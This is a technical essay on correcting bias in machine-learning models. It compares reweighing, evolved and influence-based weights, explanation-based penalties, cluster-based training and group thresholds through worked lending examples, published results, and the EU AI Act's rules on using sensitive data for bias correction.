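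Neither scheme can fix the finance rule from the student example, because the model needs the student's group as an input and reweighting doesn't add it. Half of each group is bright, so reweighing gives every student a weight of 1 and changes nothing. Inverse-size weights count each minority student four times as much as each majority student. Bright finance students then have the same total weight as finance students who are not bright, and the same is true in mathematics. A model that uses only the subject would give everyone a score of 0.5, which doesn't help the minority and is much worse for the majority.

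### What reweighing cannot see

Reweighing looks only at each group's overall outcome rate. Suppose that 25 people in each group have a high income and 25 have a low one, with these numbers of positive outcomes:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 20 of 25 (80%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |
| Low income | 5 of 25 (20%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Everyone | 25 of 50 (50%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |

Each combination of group and outcome has 25 records, as many as expected, so every weight is 1. A model that fits the data will still score people 0.5 + 0.3x in group A and 0.5 + 0.1x in group B, where x is income, coded as before. The two formulas differ only in slope. An audit that compared the importance of income in the two groups would find this difference, but reweighing would not change it.

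When a level shift and a slope shift occur together, reweighing mainly corrects the level shift. Suppose the bank's original scores match its repayment records, and the bank retrains the model with reweighing.

| Applicants | Original score | Score after reweighing |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, high income | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Group A, low income | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Group B, high income | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Group B, low income | 0.30 | 0.34 |

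The gap in average scores shrinks from 0.10 to 0.02. But when each group is used as its own reference sample, the importance of income is still about 0.30 in group A and 0.10 in group B. At a threshold of 0.6, the bank would make the same decisions as before, lending only to high-income applicants in group A.

The small remaining gap in average scores has a different cause. Reweighing equalises outcome rates in the weighted data, but the bank scores real applicants, who have no weights. This may help to explain a result in *Comprehensive Validation on Reweighting Samples for Bias Mitigation via AIF360* (2023), which tested reweighing on the Adult data. After reweighing, a decision tree no longer showed bias by two measures based on error rates, but it still showed bias by two measures of demographic parity, which reweighing builds into the training data.

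### Weighting by group, feature and outcome

A developer who wants to remove the slope shift can include income in the weights:

$$w(s,x,y)=\frac{P(Y=y\mid X=x)}{P(Y=y\mid S=s,\ X=x)}$$

Across both groups, 70% of people with high incomes and 30% of people with low incomes have positive outcomes. The weights bring each group to those rates:

| | Weight, positive | Weight, negative | Positive rate before | Positive rate after |
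|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, high income | 0.875 | 1.5 | 80% | 70% |
| Group A, low income | 1.5 | 0.875 | 20% | 30% |
| Group B, high income | 1.17 | 0.75 | 60% | 70% |
| Group B, low income | 0.75 | 1.17 | 40% | 30% |

Income now has the same importance, 0.2, in both groups. The weights may move the model closer to the truth if the original difference between the groups came from biased records. But if income really does predict the outcome less well in group B, the new model's predictions are off by ten points for everyone. The formula gives the same weights in both cases, so the developer has to find out which one applies before using them.

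The number of combinations is also a problem. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* notes that reweighing needs 2^(k+1) weights for k yes-or-no protected attributes, or 16 for three. Each yes-or-no feature added to the weights doubles that number. Adding four such features to the three attributes would give 256 combinations, and the 6,172 defendants in Chang and colleagues' COMPAS data would average only 24 per combination, with far fewer in many of them.

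Small cells produce large and unstable weights. Suppose 40% of 1,000 people have a positive outcome, but only two of the 50 people in one group do. The expected number for that group is 20, so each of the two records gets a weight of 10. If one of them were an error, the other's weight would rise to about 20, and one person would represent all the group's positive outcomes. An empty cell is worse because it has no records to weight, as in the student example, where no minority student of finance is bright.

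Developers can limit the damage by merging rare categories or capping the weights, but this makes the correction less complete. They can also choose weights by searching for the ones that give the best results, or by estimating each record's influence on the model.

### Attributions before and after reweighing

In the early experiments in *Measuring Unfairness through Game-Theoretic Interpretability*, Cesaro and Cozman trained three kinds of model on four datasets, with and without reweighing, and so went beyond the effect on race in the Adult data. The protected attribute was sex in the Adult data and in records of Taiwanese credit card customers, age in German credit data, and race in COMPAS. They measured the attribute's mean absolute SHAP value and the difference between its mean signed values in the two groups (disadvantaged minus advantaged). A negative difference means that the attribute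 favours the advantaged group.

Reweighing never made this difference more negative, and in several cases made it positive. Changes in the difference followed changes in equal opportunity much more closely than they followed changes in the ratio of the groups' selection rates. The attribute's absolute importance fell on three of the datasets and rose only on COMPAS, where the attribute was race.

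Cesaro and Cozman suggest that the COMPAS result arose because reweighing also changed how consistently the models treated similar people. But reweighing can raise the importance of a protected attribute in a simpler way. The table shows what reweighing does in the example of the bank with a single rule, where only a quarter of group B has a high income, when the model is retrained with and without group membership as an input. It assumes that the bank's scores match the repayment records.

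| | Original score | Reweighed, with group as an input | Reweighed, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, high income | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Group A, low income | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Group B, high income | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Group B, low income | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Gap in average scores | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

The original model did not use group membership. After reweighing, membership adds about 0.10 to the score of an applicant in group B, which offsets the effect of the group's lower incomes. Something similar may have happened with COMPAS, where other features such as prior record account for part of the racial gap, though the study did not test this. When the model cannot use membership, reweighing barely narrows the gap, because applicants with the same income must get the same score.

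Absolute importance can also hide a change in which group an attribute favours. After reweighting, race fell in the importance ranking for the Adult data, but Cesaro and Cozman found that its signed attributions, which had favoured white people, now favoured people who were not white. An auditor should therefore report signed values for the protected attribute as well as its rank.

*An ExplainableFair Framework for Prediction of Substance Use Disorder Treatment Completion* (2024) argues that total SHAP importance scores from two different models are not comparable, so it compares the features' ranks instead. Ranking removes differences in scale but also discards the size and direction of each effect.

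In *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, Anderson and Visweswaran (2025) compared feature ranks separately for Black people and everyone else. They trained models under an equalised odds constraint rather than reweighing the data. Using data on urinary tract infections in young children, bleeding in patients on blood thinners, and COMPAS, they concluded that the constraint can reorder the features, sometimes differently in the two groups. This conclusion is hard to judge because their statistical test checks whether the old and new rankings are correlated at all, and they treat a failure to find a correlation as evidence that the rankings differ. With the seven features in the infection data, even a correlation of 0.7 would not be statistically significant.

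The constraint cut the largest gap in error rates for the infection models from 29–54 percentage points to 3–16. But the neural network's gap narrowed because it detected almost no infections in anyone. Its true positive rate fell from 53% to about 1%.

### Which group pays for reweighing

Ionescu and colleagues studied when reweighing does harm. Real records can contain the biases that a correction is meant to remove, so the researchers simulated people whose outcomes were known and accurate. Each dataset had 10,000 people, 7,000 for training and 3,000 for testing. Group A was either 20% or 50% of the total. The outcome, which might be a disease, affected 10% of group B and 7%, 10% or 13.5% of group A. The researchers repeated each of the six combinations of group size and outcome rate 3,000 times and trained six kinds of model with and without reweighing. All the models had group membership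 as an input.

When the groups had the same prevalence, reweighing made almost no difference. When prevalence differed, it roughly halved the gap in positive predictions and greatly reduced the gap in false negative rates. But part of this improvement came from missing more cases in the group with the higher prevalence. The table gives the results for logistic regression.

| Group with the higher prevalence | Its prevalence | Change in its false negative rate | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members |
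|---|---|---|---|
| Minority (20% of people) | 13.5% | +6.1 points | 82 |
| Half of people | 13.5% | +3.6 points | 48 |
| Half of people | 10% | +5.3 points | 53 |
| Majority (80% of people) | 10% | +2.0 points | 20 |

In the first row, the minority's false negative rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%. This rise accounted for 74% of the reduction in the gap between groups, and the other 26% came from better results for the majority.

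The formula for the odds shows that reweighing affects the minority group most, because it moves each group's predictions towards the overall prevalence, which is closer to the larger group's prevalence. In the simulations, the log-odds for the higher-prevalence group shifted by −0.26 when it was the minority and by −0.07 when it was the majority.

The reported rates also imply that reweighing shifted missed cases from the majority to the minority while barely changing the total. In a population of 10,000 where the minority has the higher prevalence, it would cause about 16 more missed cases among the 2,000 people in the minority and about 17 fewer among the 8,000 in the majority. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy and the gap between the groups would conclude that reweighing had improved fairness with no downside.

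Reweighing raised the false negative rate of a higher-prevalence minority by 3.9 to 6.2 points in all six models. With decision trees, it widened the gap between the two groups' false negative rates from 0.3 to 4.3 points, with the minority now worse off.

The simulations used only one protected attribute, other features that were unrelated to group membership, and a threshold of 0.5 for every model, so these numbers are not estimates for any real application. The effects could be quite different when a model has only proxies for the group, as the bank example suggests.

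Inaccurate records could also turn the harm into a benefit. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression, which doctors may diagnose less often in minority women because these women get less screening. The recorded prevalence would then be too low, and reweighing would raise the group's predictions. If the minority's true prevalence is higher than the majority's and its records are accurate, the same method would miss more of its cases. In COMPAS, where a positive prediction can lead to detention, lowering predictions for the group with the higher recorded rate would spare some people who would not reoffend.

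Reweighing therefore suits cases where there is good reason to want equal rates of positive predictions, such as evidence that past decisions favoured one group over another. Ionescu and colleagues suggest that a developer who wants equal false negative rates might do better with a separate threshold for each group, although they did not test this. Users may not realise that they are choosing between definitions of fairness. In *BiMi Sheets*, Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) examined the online documentation of AI Fairness 360, a widely used toolkit that includes reweighing. They found no statement of which definition of fairness reweighing pursues, what it guarantees, or whether it can handle several protected attributes together.

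### Finding the people who lose

Group averages do not show which people receive different decisions after a bias correction. Nizhnichenkov, Nair and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining knock-on effects of bias mitigation*, tried to describe these people with a decision tree. They applied seven corrections, not including reweighing, to the Adult data, a bank's marketing records and a synthetic set of job applications. They sorted people by whether they gained, lost or were treated the same as before, then trained the tree to predict each person's category.

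They conclude that every correction harmed some people who would otherwise have had a favourable outcome. Their method does not establish this, because it compares the corrected predictions with the true outcomes instead of with the original model's predictions. The "losers" are the corrected model's false negatives. One correction left accuracy on the Adult data unchanged at 84.3%, yet they count 10.3% of people as losing from it. The original model may already have been wrong about many of them.

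The descriptions were also unreliable. One rule for the job applications picked out men with good grades who spoke no foreign language, did not swim and had not applied to a particular company. The tree that produced it had a precision of 33.9% for people who lost, so about two thirds of those it identified as losing had not lost.

The idea is still useful if an auditor instead compares each person's decision before and after the correction, then searches for subgroups in which favourable decisions became unfavourable. For reweighing with group membership as an input, it follows from the formula that these will be people in the group with the higher positive rate whose original scores were just above the threshold. If the bank in the last example used a lending threshold of 0.78, high-income applicants in group A would lose their loans, while those in group B, who are equally likely to repay,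 would keep theirs.

### Group labels and the law

Reweighing requires knowing the group of every person in the training data. Many organisations do not record race or religion, and the law restricts those that want to. In the European Union, data such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation are special categories of personal data, which organisations may process only on specific grounds. Sex and age are not special categories, but the ordinary rules on personal data still apply to them.

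The EU's AI Act originally let providers of high-risk AI systems use special categories to correct bias, under Article 10(5). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted that paragraph and put a new Article 4a in its place. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the text. Providers of high-risk systems may now process such data "exceptionally" and only as far as "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. They must meet six conditions:

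- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
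- The provider's records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not do.

Article 4a's main change is to extend the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. They must meet the same conditions, and the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The article does not require them to look for bias. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, criticises the reform for weakening or complicating the safeguards on special categories of data. According to the regulation's preamble, the previous safeguards continue to apply, so the criticism is strongest on the increase in the number of organisations that may process such data.

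Two of the conditions complicate the audits described earlier. A company that deletes its group labels after correcting a model cannot use them to check the model again a year later, when its applicants may have changed. If the company may not share the labels, an outside auditor may have to send it calculations to run instead of receiving the data.

The permission also fits some uses of reweighing better than others. A developer can use ethnicity to calculate the weights, train a model without it, and then delete the labels, but the bank example shows that this may achieve little. The version that narrows the gap needs each new applicant's ethnicity and gives different scores to people who differ only in ethnicity. Article 4a covers the detection and correction of bias, but does not expressly allow a lender to keep using ethnicity in every decision. Such a model also risks what Anderson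 and Visweswaran call disparate treatment, explicitly treating people differently because of their group. A developer would need a separate legal justification for that, even if the aim was to reduce a disparity.

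## Corrections chosen from the model's behaviour

Reweighing computes its weights from counts of group and outcome, so they don't depend on how the model behaves. Other methods train a model first, measure how it treats each group, and choose a correction based on the results. Some measure error rates, some measure the effect of individual training records on each group, and others use explanations. Each method can correct only the kinds of unfairness that its measurement detects.

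### Searching for weights

*Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* keeps one weight for each combination of group and outcome, as reweighing does, but finds the weights by trial and error. It uses a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection:

1. Draw 20 sets of weights at random, with every weight between 0 and 2.
2. Train a model with each set, and measure its predictive performance and fairness on held-out parts of the training data.
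3. Choose pairs of parents, favouring sets that no other set beats on both measures.
4. Create 20 new sets by mixing the parents' weights and occasionally changing one at random, then test them in the same way.
5. Keep the best 20 of the 40 sets, and return to step 3.

After 50 generations, the search has tested 1,000 sets of weights, and the developer can choose among the models with the best trade-offs between prediction and fairness.

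The study compared evolved weights with reweighing and with equal weights on 11 datasets, including two on depression around childbirth. For each method it trained 1,000 random forests, plotted their error against their unfairness, and measured how much of the plot the best ones covered. The table shows the number of datasets on which the evolved weights did significantly better than both alternatives.

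| Measure of prediction | Fairness as demographic parity | Fairness as similar false negative rates |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| AUC | 7 of 11 | 5 of 11 |

Overall, reweighing did no better than equal weights on either fairness measure. But the comparison favours the search. The 1,000 reweighing models all used the same weights and differed only in their random starting points, while the search produced 1,000 different trade-offs, which cover more of the plot. The study also picked the best models by their results on the test data, which a developer could not do. Evolved weights therefore offer a wider choice, but someone who had to pick one set in advance might do no better than with reweighing.

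The paper suggests that the search does best with parity because parity is easy to improve without helping anyone. In its example, neither of the two people in group A gets a favourable prediction, while three of the four in group B do. After the search, only one person in group B gets one. The parity gap has fallen from 75 percentage points to 25 and accuracy is still four out of six, but nobody in group A has gained, and one of the two people who lost a favourable prediction deserved it.

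Because the weights depend only on group and outcome, the search, like reweighing, can correct a level shift but not a slope shift.

### Weights from each record's influence

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *IFFair*, give each training record a weight that depends on how it affects the two groups. They use influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one record were missing, without retraining it. The estimated effect of removing record z on the total loss of group a is proportional to

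$$I_a(z)=\Bigl(\sum_{z_j\in a}\nabla L(z_j)\Bigr)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

The gradient ∇L(z) measures how quickly the loss on record z changes as each parameter changes. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and multiplying the gradient by the inverse of H converts it into the change in the parameters if the record were removed. The sum over group a then converts that change into a change in the group's loss. A negative result means that removing the record would reduce the group's loss.

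Suppose a model can only give everyone the same score, and its loss is half the squared error. Six of the eight people in group A have a positive outcome, and neither of the two people in group B does. The loss is lowest when the score is 0.6. The gradient for each person is the score minus the outcome, and H is 1, so a positive record in group A has a gradient of −0.4. The gradients add up to 1.2 in group B and −1.2 in group A, so the record's influence is −0.48 on group B and +0.48 on group A. Removing it would lower everyone's score to about 0.56, which would reduce the loss for group B and increase it for group A.

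It is no accident that the two figures are equal and opposite. When training has minimised the total loss, the gradients of all the records add up to zero, so one group's sum is always minus the other's. To a first approximation, any record whose removal helps one group harms the other by the same amount. (Most real models also have a penalty for complexity, which makes this less exact.)

Yang and colleagues look for records whose removal would help the disadvantaged group relative to the other. One version of their method gives all these records the same reduced weight. The other sets each record's weight separately, making the smallest total reduction that achieves a chosen share of the possible gains in fairness and accuracy. Neither version raises any weight above 1, and the finished model needs group membership only if it was already an input.

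The method can help when two groups share a rule that fits one of them badly, because lowering the weights moves the rule towards that group. But it has no effect if each group already has its own rule that fits its records as well as possible, as in the bank's model. There, each group's gradients add up to zero separately, so every record has zero influence on both groups. Income would therefore still have a weight of 0.3 in group A's scores and 0.1 in group B's.

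Yang and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets with logistic regression and a neural network. The table shows the neural network's results for the version with individual weights, alongside those for the inverse-size weights described earlier. The gap appears to be the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates. The paper defines it as their average, but some reported values are above 1, which is impossible for an average. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

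| Dataset | Gap, original | Gap, inverse-size weights | Gap, influence weights | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, inverse-size weights | Accuracy, influence weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 12.3 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 96.9 | 92.7 | 96.8 |
| German credit | 19.6 | 42.8 | 5.2 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 79.0 |
| Law students | 16.0 | 13.3 | 12.4 | 90.6 | 77.1 | 90.7 |
| Adult | 20.2 | 10.9 | 14.2 | 84.2 | 80.3 | 84.1 |
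| COMPAS | 28.2 | 7.6 | 11.8 | 62.0 | 59.2 | 61.7 |
| Crime in US communities | 36.9 | 22.4 | 27.7 | 81.0 | 74.4 | 79.5 |
| Use of medical care | 20.3 | 9.8 | 6.7 | 85.2 | 78.5 | 85.2 |

Influence weights narrowed the gap on every dataset and lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points. Inverse-size weights narrowed the gap further on three datasets but usually lowered accuracy much more, and on the small German dataset they more than doubled the gap. Influence weights hurt performance more than accuracy alone shows, however, since they also lowered AUC on all seven datasets, by up to 2.9 points.

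The paper reports that its method improved four fairness measures at once. Chouldechova, and separately Kleinberg and colleagues, proved that certain gaps cannot all be zero. The reported improvement is compatible with those theorems because influence weights narrowed the gaps without closing them, and the experiments did not measure predictive parity.

### Training without group labels

All the methods so far require each person's group. Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, tried to make medical-imaging models fairer without this information. They first train a network to make diagnoses and use its internal representation of each image to sort the images into clusters that look alike. A statistical criterion chooses the number of clusters, which was seven for a collection of 9,948 skin images. They then train a model with a penalty for unfairness between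 clusters, in the same way that other methods penalise unfairness between demographic groups. One version of the loss is

$$L=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i+\lambda\,\max_k R_k$$

where ℓ_i is the loss on image i and R_k the average loss in cluster k. This is reweighting that adapts as training proceeds, because the second term adds weight only to images in the cluster with the highest loss. If that cluster contains a tenth of the images and λ is 0.1, each of its images counts twice as much as any other.

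Masroor and colleagues tested six training methods on skin images, with patients grouped by sex, age and skin type, and on mammograms, with patients grouped by age. They ran each method with demographic labels and again with clusters. For the best method, the average AUC gap between demographic groups fell from 0.082 with the labels to 0.067 with clusters, and the AUC for the worst-served group rose from 0.851 to 0.869. The gap also narrowed for four of the other methods but widened for one, from 0.095 to 0.106.

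Surprisingly, clusters worked better than the demographic groups themselves, even though they overlapped only weakly with sex, age and skin type. The paper explains this with a proof that no demographic group can have a higher average loss than the worst cluster. But the proof assumes that every demographic group consists of whole clusters, and the seven skin clusters were each between 39% and 70% men. If a cluster has 90 men with a loss of 0.1 and ten women with a loss of 1, its average loss is only 0.19, so training may give it little weight.

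Another possible explanation is that the clusters separate easy cases from hard ones. The share of malignant images ranged from 0% to 66% across clusters, and predictions were least reliable where malignancy was most common. Concentrating on those clusters could help patients from every group. If so, the method would be useful against hidden weaknesses in a model, but would not be especially likely to correct a level shift, a slope shift or a proxy. A hospital would still need demographic labels for some patients to check whether the gaps between groups had narrowed.

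### Editing the training records

Explanations can guide a correction by identifying which facts in the training data to change. Bian (2025), in *FairSHAP*, starts from a measure of how much a prediction depends on the protected attribute:

$$D(x)=\bigl|f(x,\,Z=0)-f(x,\,Z=1)\bigr|$$

Here x is everything about a person except the protected attribute Z. The method has four steps:

1. Match each person with the most similar person in the other group who has the same recorded outcome.
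2. Use Shapley values to divide the difference in D between the two people among their features, with the match as the reference sample.
3. Replace every feature whose attribution is at least 0.05 with the match's value.
4. Retrain the model on the edited records.

In the bank example, D is 0.3 for applicants with high incomes (0.8 in group A against 0.5 in group B) and 0.1 for those with low incomes. Suppose a high-income applicant in group A repaid a loan, and the most similar person in group B who repaid has a low income. Income accounts for the whole difference of 0.2, so the method changes the applicant's income from high to low. The training data then contain one more low-income borrower in group A who repaid, so the retrained model gives income less weight in that group. This reduces the slope shift, but it puts a false income in the records.

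If the model has only a level shift, D is 0.1 for everyone, so every attribution is zero and the method changes nothing. The method also changes nothing if the model does not use the protected attribute as an input, because D is zero even if a proxy lowers one group's scores.

Bian tested the method with XGBoost models on five datasets and changed at most 1.6% of the values in each. The table gives results for four datasets before and after the correction, in percentages or percentage points.

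| Dataset and attribute | Average D | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, sex | 7.9 → 2.4 | 5.1 → 3.0 | 12.9 → 11.3 | 66.5 → 66.3 |
| COMPAS, sex | 8.8 → 6.3 | 15.5 → 13.3 | 12.4 → 9.9 | 67.0 → 66.1 |
| COMPAS, race | 10.0 → 8.4 | 14.4 → 13.4 | 14.4 → 15.7 | 66.9 → 66.3 |
| Adult, sex | 3.2 → 2.7 | 18.1 → 15.6 | 7.4 → 3.9 | 87.2 → 86.9 |
| Adult, race | 4.0 → 2.8 | 10.3 → 8.5 | 8.1 → 2.9 | 87.2 → 87.2 |
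| Credit card default, sex | 2.3 → 2.1 | 3.4 → 3.1 | 3.5 → 2.2 | 81.4 → 81.5 |

Most gaps narrowed a little with almost no loss of accuracy, but large parity gaps remained in COMPAS and Adult. To test whether the attributions mattered, Bian also replaced a similar number of values with matched ones chosen at random. In the Adult data, D for sex fell almost as far, to 2.8 points, but the parity gap did not narrow, so choosing features by their attributions helped there.

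Bian proves that the edits reduce D, up to an interaction term that is small when the matches are close. The proof applies to the original model's predictions for the edited records. A bank cares about how the retrained model will score new applicants, whose records are unedited, and only the experiments provide evidence about that.

Equalised explainability, an idea from Wang and Wu (2024), aims for the same distribution of explanations in every group. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, their method reconstructs the data to bring the distributions closer together. The survey expresses the goal as

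$$W\bigl(\{\phi(x):x\in D_1\},\ \{\phi(x):x\in D_0\}\bigr)\le\varepsilon$$

where φ(x) is a person's list of attributions, D₁ and D₀ are the two groups, and ε is the largest acceptable difference. W is the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form is the smallest average amount by which one group's attributions would have to move to match the other's. In the bank example, the income attributions are ±0.25 in group A and ±0.15 in group B, so the distance is 0.10. Unlike the AUC in the classifier test for equal treatment, the distance stays small when the difference is trivial. It would be only 0.002 for attributions of ±0.201 and ±0.199.

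The survey reports no results for the method, which it describes as changing the training data without retraining the model. If the model stays the same, its decisions about new applicants do too, and only the explanations become more equal. The survey warns that equalising attributions can leave the cause of a disparity in place, such as a poor internal representation of a group with few records. Retraining on the reconstructed data could change decisions, but the objection to equal treatment would then also apply. At the bank with a single rule, equalising the attributions would mean either falsifying incomes or ignoring them.

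### Penalising explanations that depend on the group

A developer can also change what the model learns without changing the data. In the hate-speech experiments, Wang and colleagues penalised reliance on words that identify a group. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* applies a penalty to every feature, so nobody has to list the sensitive ones in advance.

The method, Group Counterfactual Integrated Gradients, explains each prediction twice. One explanation compares the person with the average member of group 0 who has the same true outcome, and the other with the average member of group 1 who has that outcome. Each explanation is a list of integrated gradients, which add up the model's gradients along a straight path from the average person to the real one. The method rescales both lists to the same length, so that only the relative importance of the features matters,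 and measures the distance between them:

$$V(x)=\left\lVert\frac{e_0}{\lVert e_0\rVert}-\frac{e_1}{\lVert e_1\rVert}\right\rVert$$

Training then minimises the sum of the ordinary prediction loss, a multiple of the average V, and a multiple of a penalty for unequal error rates. Computing the gradients at 8 to 16 points along each path makes training roughly that many times slower.

Suppose a lender's score is income plus a number for the applicant's postcode. Among people who repay, average income is 0 on some scale in both groups, but the average postcode number is 1 in group A and −1 in group B. For an applicant with an income of 2 and a postcode number of 0, the explanation is (2, −1) relative to group A and (2, 1) relative to group B. The postcode therefore seems to count against the applicant when compared with group A and in the applicant's favour when compared with group B. After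 rescaling, V is 0.89. Halving the weight on postcode lowers V to 0.49, and removing postcode from the score lowers it to zero.

The penalty therefore discourages the use of any feature whose average differs between groups among people with the same outcome. That makes it suitable for proxies, but it can also discourage the use of legitimate features. At the bank with a single rule, 80% of the people who repay in group A have high incomes, compared with 57% in group B. If the bank used other features as well, the penalty would push its model to rely less on income, even though income predicts repayment equally well in both groups.

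The paper tested the combined training method on four datasets. The table compares the results with those of the same kind of network trained without either penalty. F1 measures predictive performance by combining the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases the model finds.

| Dataset | Explanation gap (V) | Gap in error rates | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.190 → 0.066 | 0.333 → 0.120 | 0.830 → 0.833 |
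| COMPAS | 0.193 → 0.034 | 0.023 → 0.023 | 0.967 → 0.967 |
| Adult | 0.191 → 0.054 | 0.142 → 0.141 | 0.669 → 0.676 |
| Bank marketing | 0.169 → 0.057 | 0.076 → 0.062 | 0.538 → 0.534 |

The explanations became much more similar with little loss of performance, but the gap in error rates fell substantially only for German credit, the smallest dataset. Even that improvement may have come from the penalty for unequal error rates. Across 140 models from all the methods compared, the gap in error rates accounted for only 6% of the variation in the explanation gap, so neither gap can be reliably estimated from the other.

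The COMPAS result deserves less weight than the others. An F1 of 0.967 is implausibly high for a dataset on which the models of Bian and of Yang and colleagues had an accuracy of about two thirds or less, so the inputs may include something that reveals the outcome. A second COMPAS experiment, which tested the penalties separately, also gave very different figures. The unpenalised model's explanation gap was 0.030, compared with 0.193 in the first experiment, and the explanation penalty alone reduced it only to 0.028.

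### Separate models and thresholds

When a model serves a group badly, the most direct response is to train a separate model on that group alone. This worked for the COMPAS subgroup in which prior convictions counted for more, but a separate model cannot learn from the rest of the data. Responsible AI Toolbox's *Cohort Case Study 2*, a tutorial for a software toolkit, shows how much this can matter by predicting who has a high income in US census data, first with one model for everyone and then with a separate model for each racial group.

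| Group | People in the test data | AUC, one model | AUC, separate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 13,946 | 0.924 | 0.924 |
| Black | 1,561 | 0.950 | 0.921 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 480 | 0.905 | 0.882 |
| American Indian or Eskimo | 159 | 0.964 | 0.723 |
| Other | 135 | 0.980 | 0.827 |

The white group lost nothing, while the two smallest groups lost the most. Separate models for men and women made little difference because both groups are large.

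The tutorial reports mixed results from training separate models for people grouped by their relationship to the rest of the household. For those recorded as someone's child, F1 rose from 0.565 to 0.725. But AUC fell in all six groups, so the separate models were worse at ranking people by their chance of a high income. The higher F1 probably came from a different threshold, which the developer could have changed without training a new model.

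Responsible AI Toolbox also shows how easily a developer can balance a dataset as a whole without helping its small groups. The tutorial added artificial high-income records until high and low incomes were equally common overall. About 93% of the new records described husbands, raising the share of husbands with high incomes from 45% to 75%. People recorded as someone's child had only 67 high-income records and gained ten more. To help a small group, a developer has to add or reweight records within it.

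Setting a separate threshold for each group needs much less data, because it leaves the model unchanged. In the bank example, lowering group B's threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 would give loans to high-income applicants in both groups. But their scores would stay the same, so if the bank also used the scores to set interest rates, group B's high-income applicants would still pay more.

Setting thresholds can also greatly reduce predictive performance. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* included Hardt and colleagues' thresholding method in its comparison. On the bank marketing data, the method reduced the gap in error rates from 0.076 to 0.052 but more than halved F1, from 0.538 to 0.253. On Adult, the gap widened from 0.142 to 0.175.

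Many people object to separate models and thresholds because they treat people differently by design, which may be illegal in some settings. But reweighing does the same thing less visibly when group membership is an input. If the model fits the weighted data exactly, an applicant in group g whose original score was p now passes a threshold of 0.5 when

$$p\ \ge\ \frac{w(g,0)}{w(g,0)+w(g,1)}$$

where w(g, 1) and w(g, 0) are the weights for positive and negative outcomes in that group. In the example where 60% of group A and 20% of group B had positive outcomes, reweighing is equivalent to using the original scores with a threshold of 0.69 for group A and 0.27 for group B. Evolved weights amount to a search for the best pair of thresholds. Anyone who objects to explicit thresholds on principle should object to these weights too.

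The objection is weaker when accuracy requires different rules for the groups, as in the student example. At the bank, suppose high-income applicants in group B repay 80% of the time but score only 0.5. A model that scored them correctly would approve them at the same threshold as everyone else. If they instead repay only 50% of the time, approving them means accepting a risk the bank would refuse in group A. The bank might justify that as a remedy for past discrimination, but not as a better prediction.

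### Matching the correction to the finding

Most of these methods treat the recorded outcomes as correct, so the developer should check the records for bias before choosing one. The table is meant for use after an audit has made this check.

| Finding | Corrections that can address it | Check to run afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Biased records give one group too few positive outcomes | Reweighing or evolved weights, with group as an input; separate thresholds | Selection rates and error rates in each group, and which people lost a favourable decision |
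| A feature counts differently in two groups but predicts outcomes equally well in both | Weights based on group, feature and outcome; FairSHAP, if some false values in the training data are acceptable | The feature's importance with each group as its own reference sample, and scores against outcomes at each level of the feature |
| A feature counts equally in two groups but predicts outcomes differently | Adding group as an input; separate models, if both groups are large | AUC and error rates in each group, on new data |
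| A proxy lowers one group's scores | Removing the proxy; Group Counterfactual Integrated Gradients | Whether a classifier like that of Mougan and colleagues can still guess the group from the attributions of people with the same relevant features, using a different explanation method from the one in training |
| The model does badly on a small group with few or poor records | More records from that group; influence-based weights in a shared model; hidden cohorts, if group labels are missing | AUC and error rates for the group, with confidence intervals, on people whose group is known |
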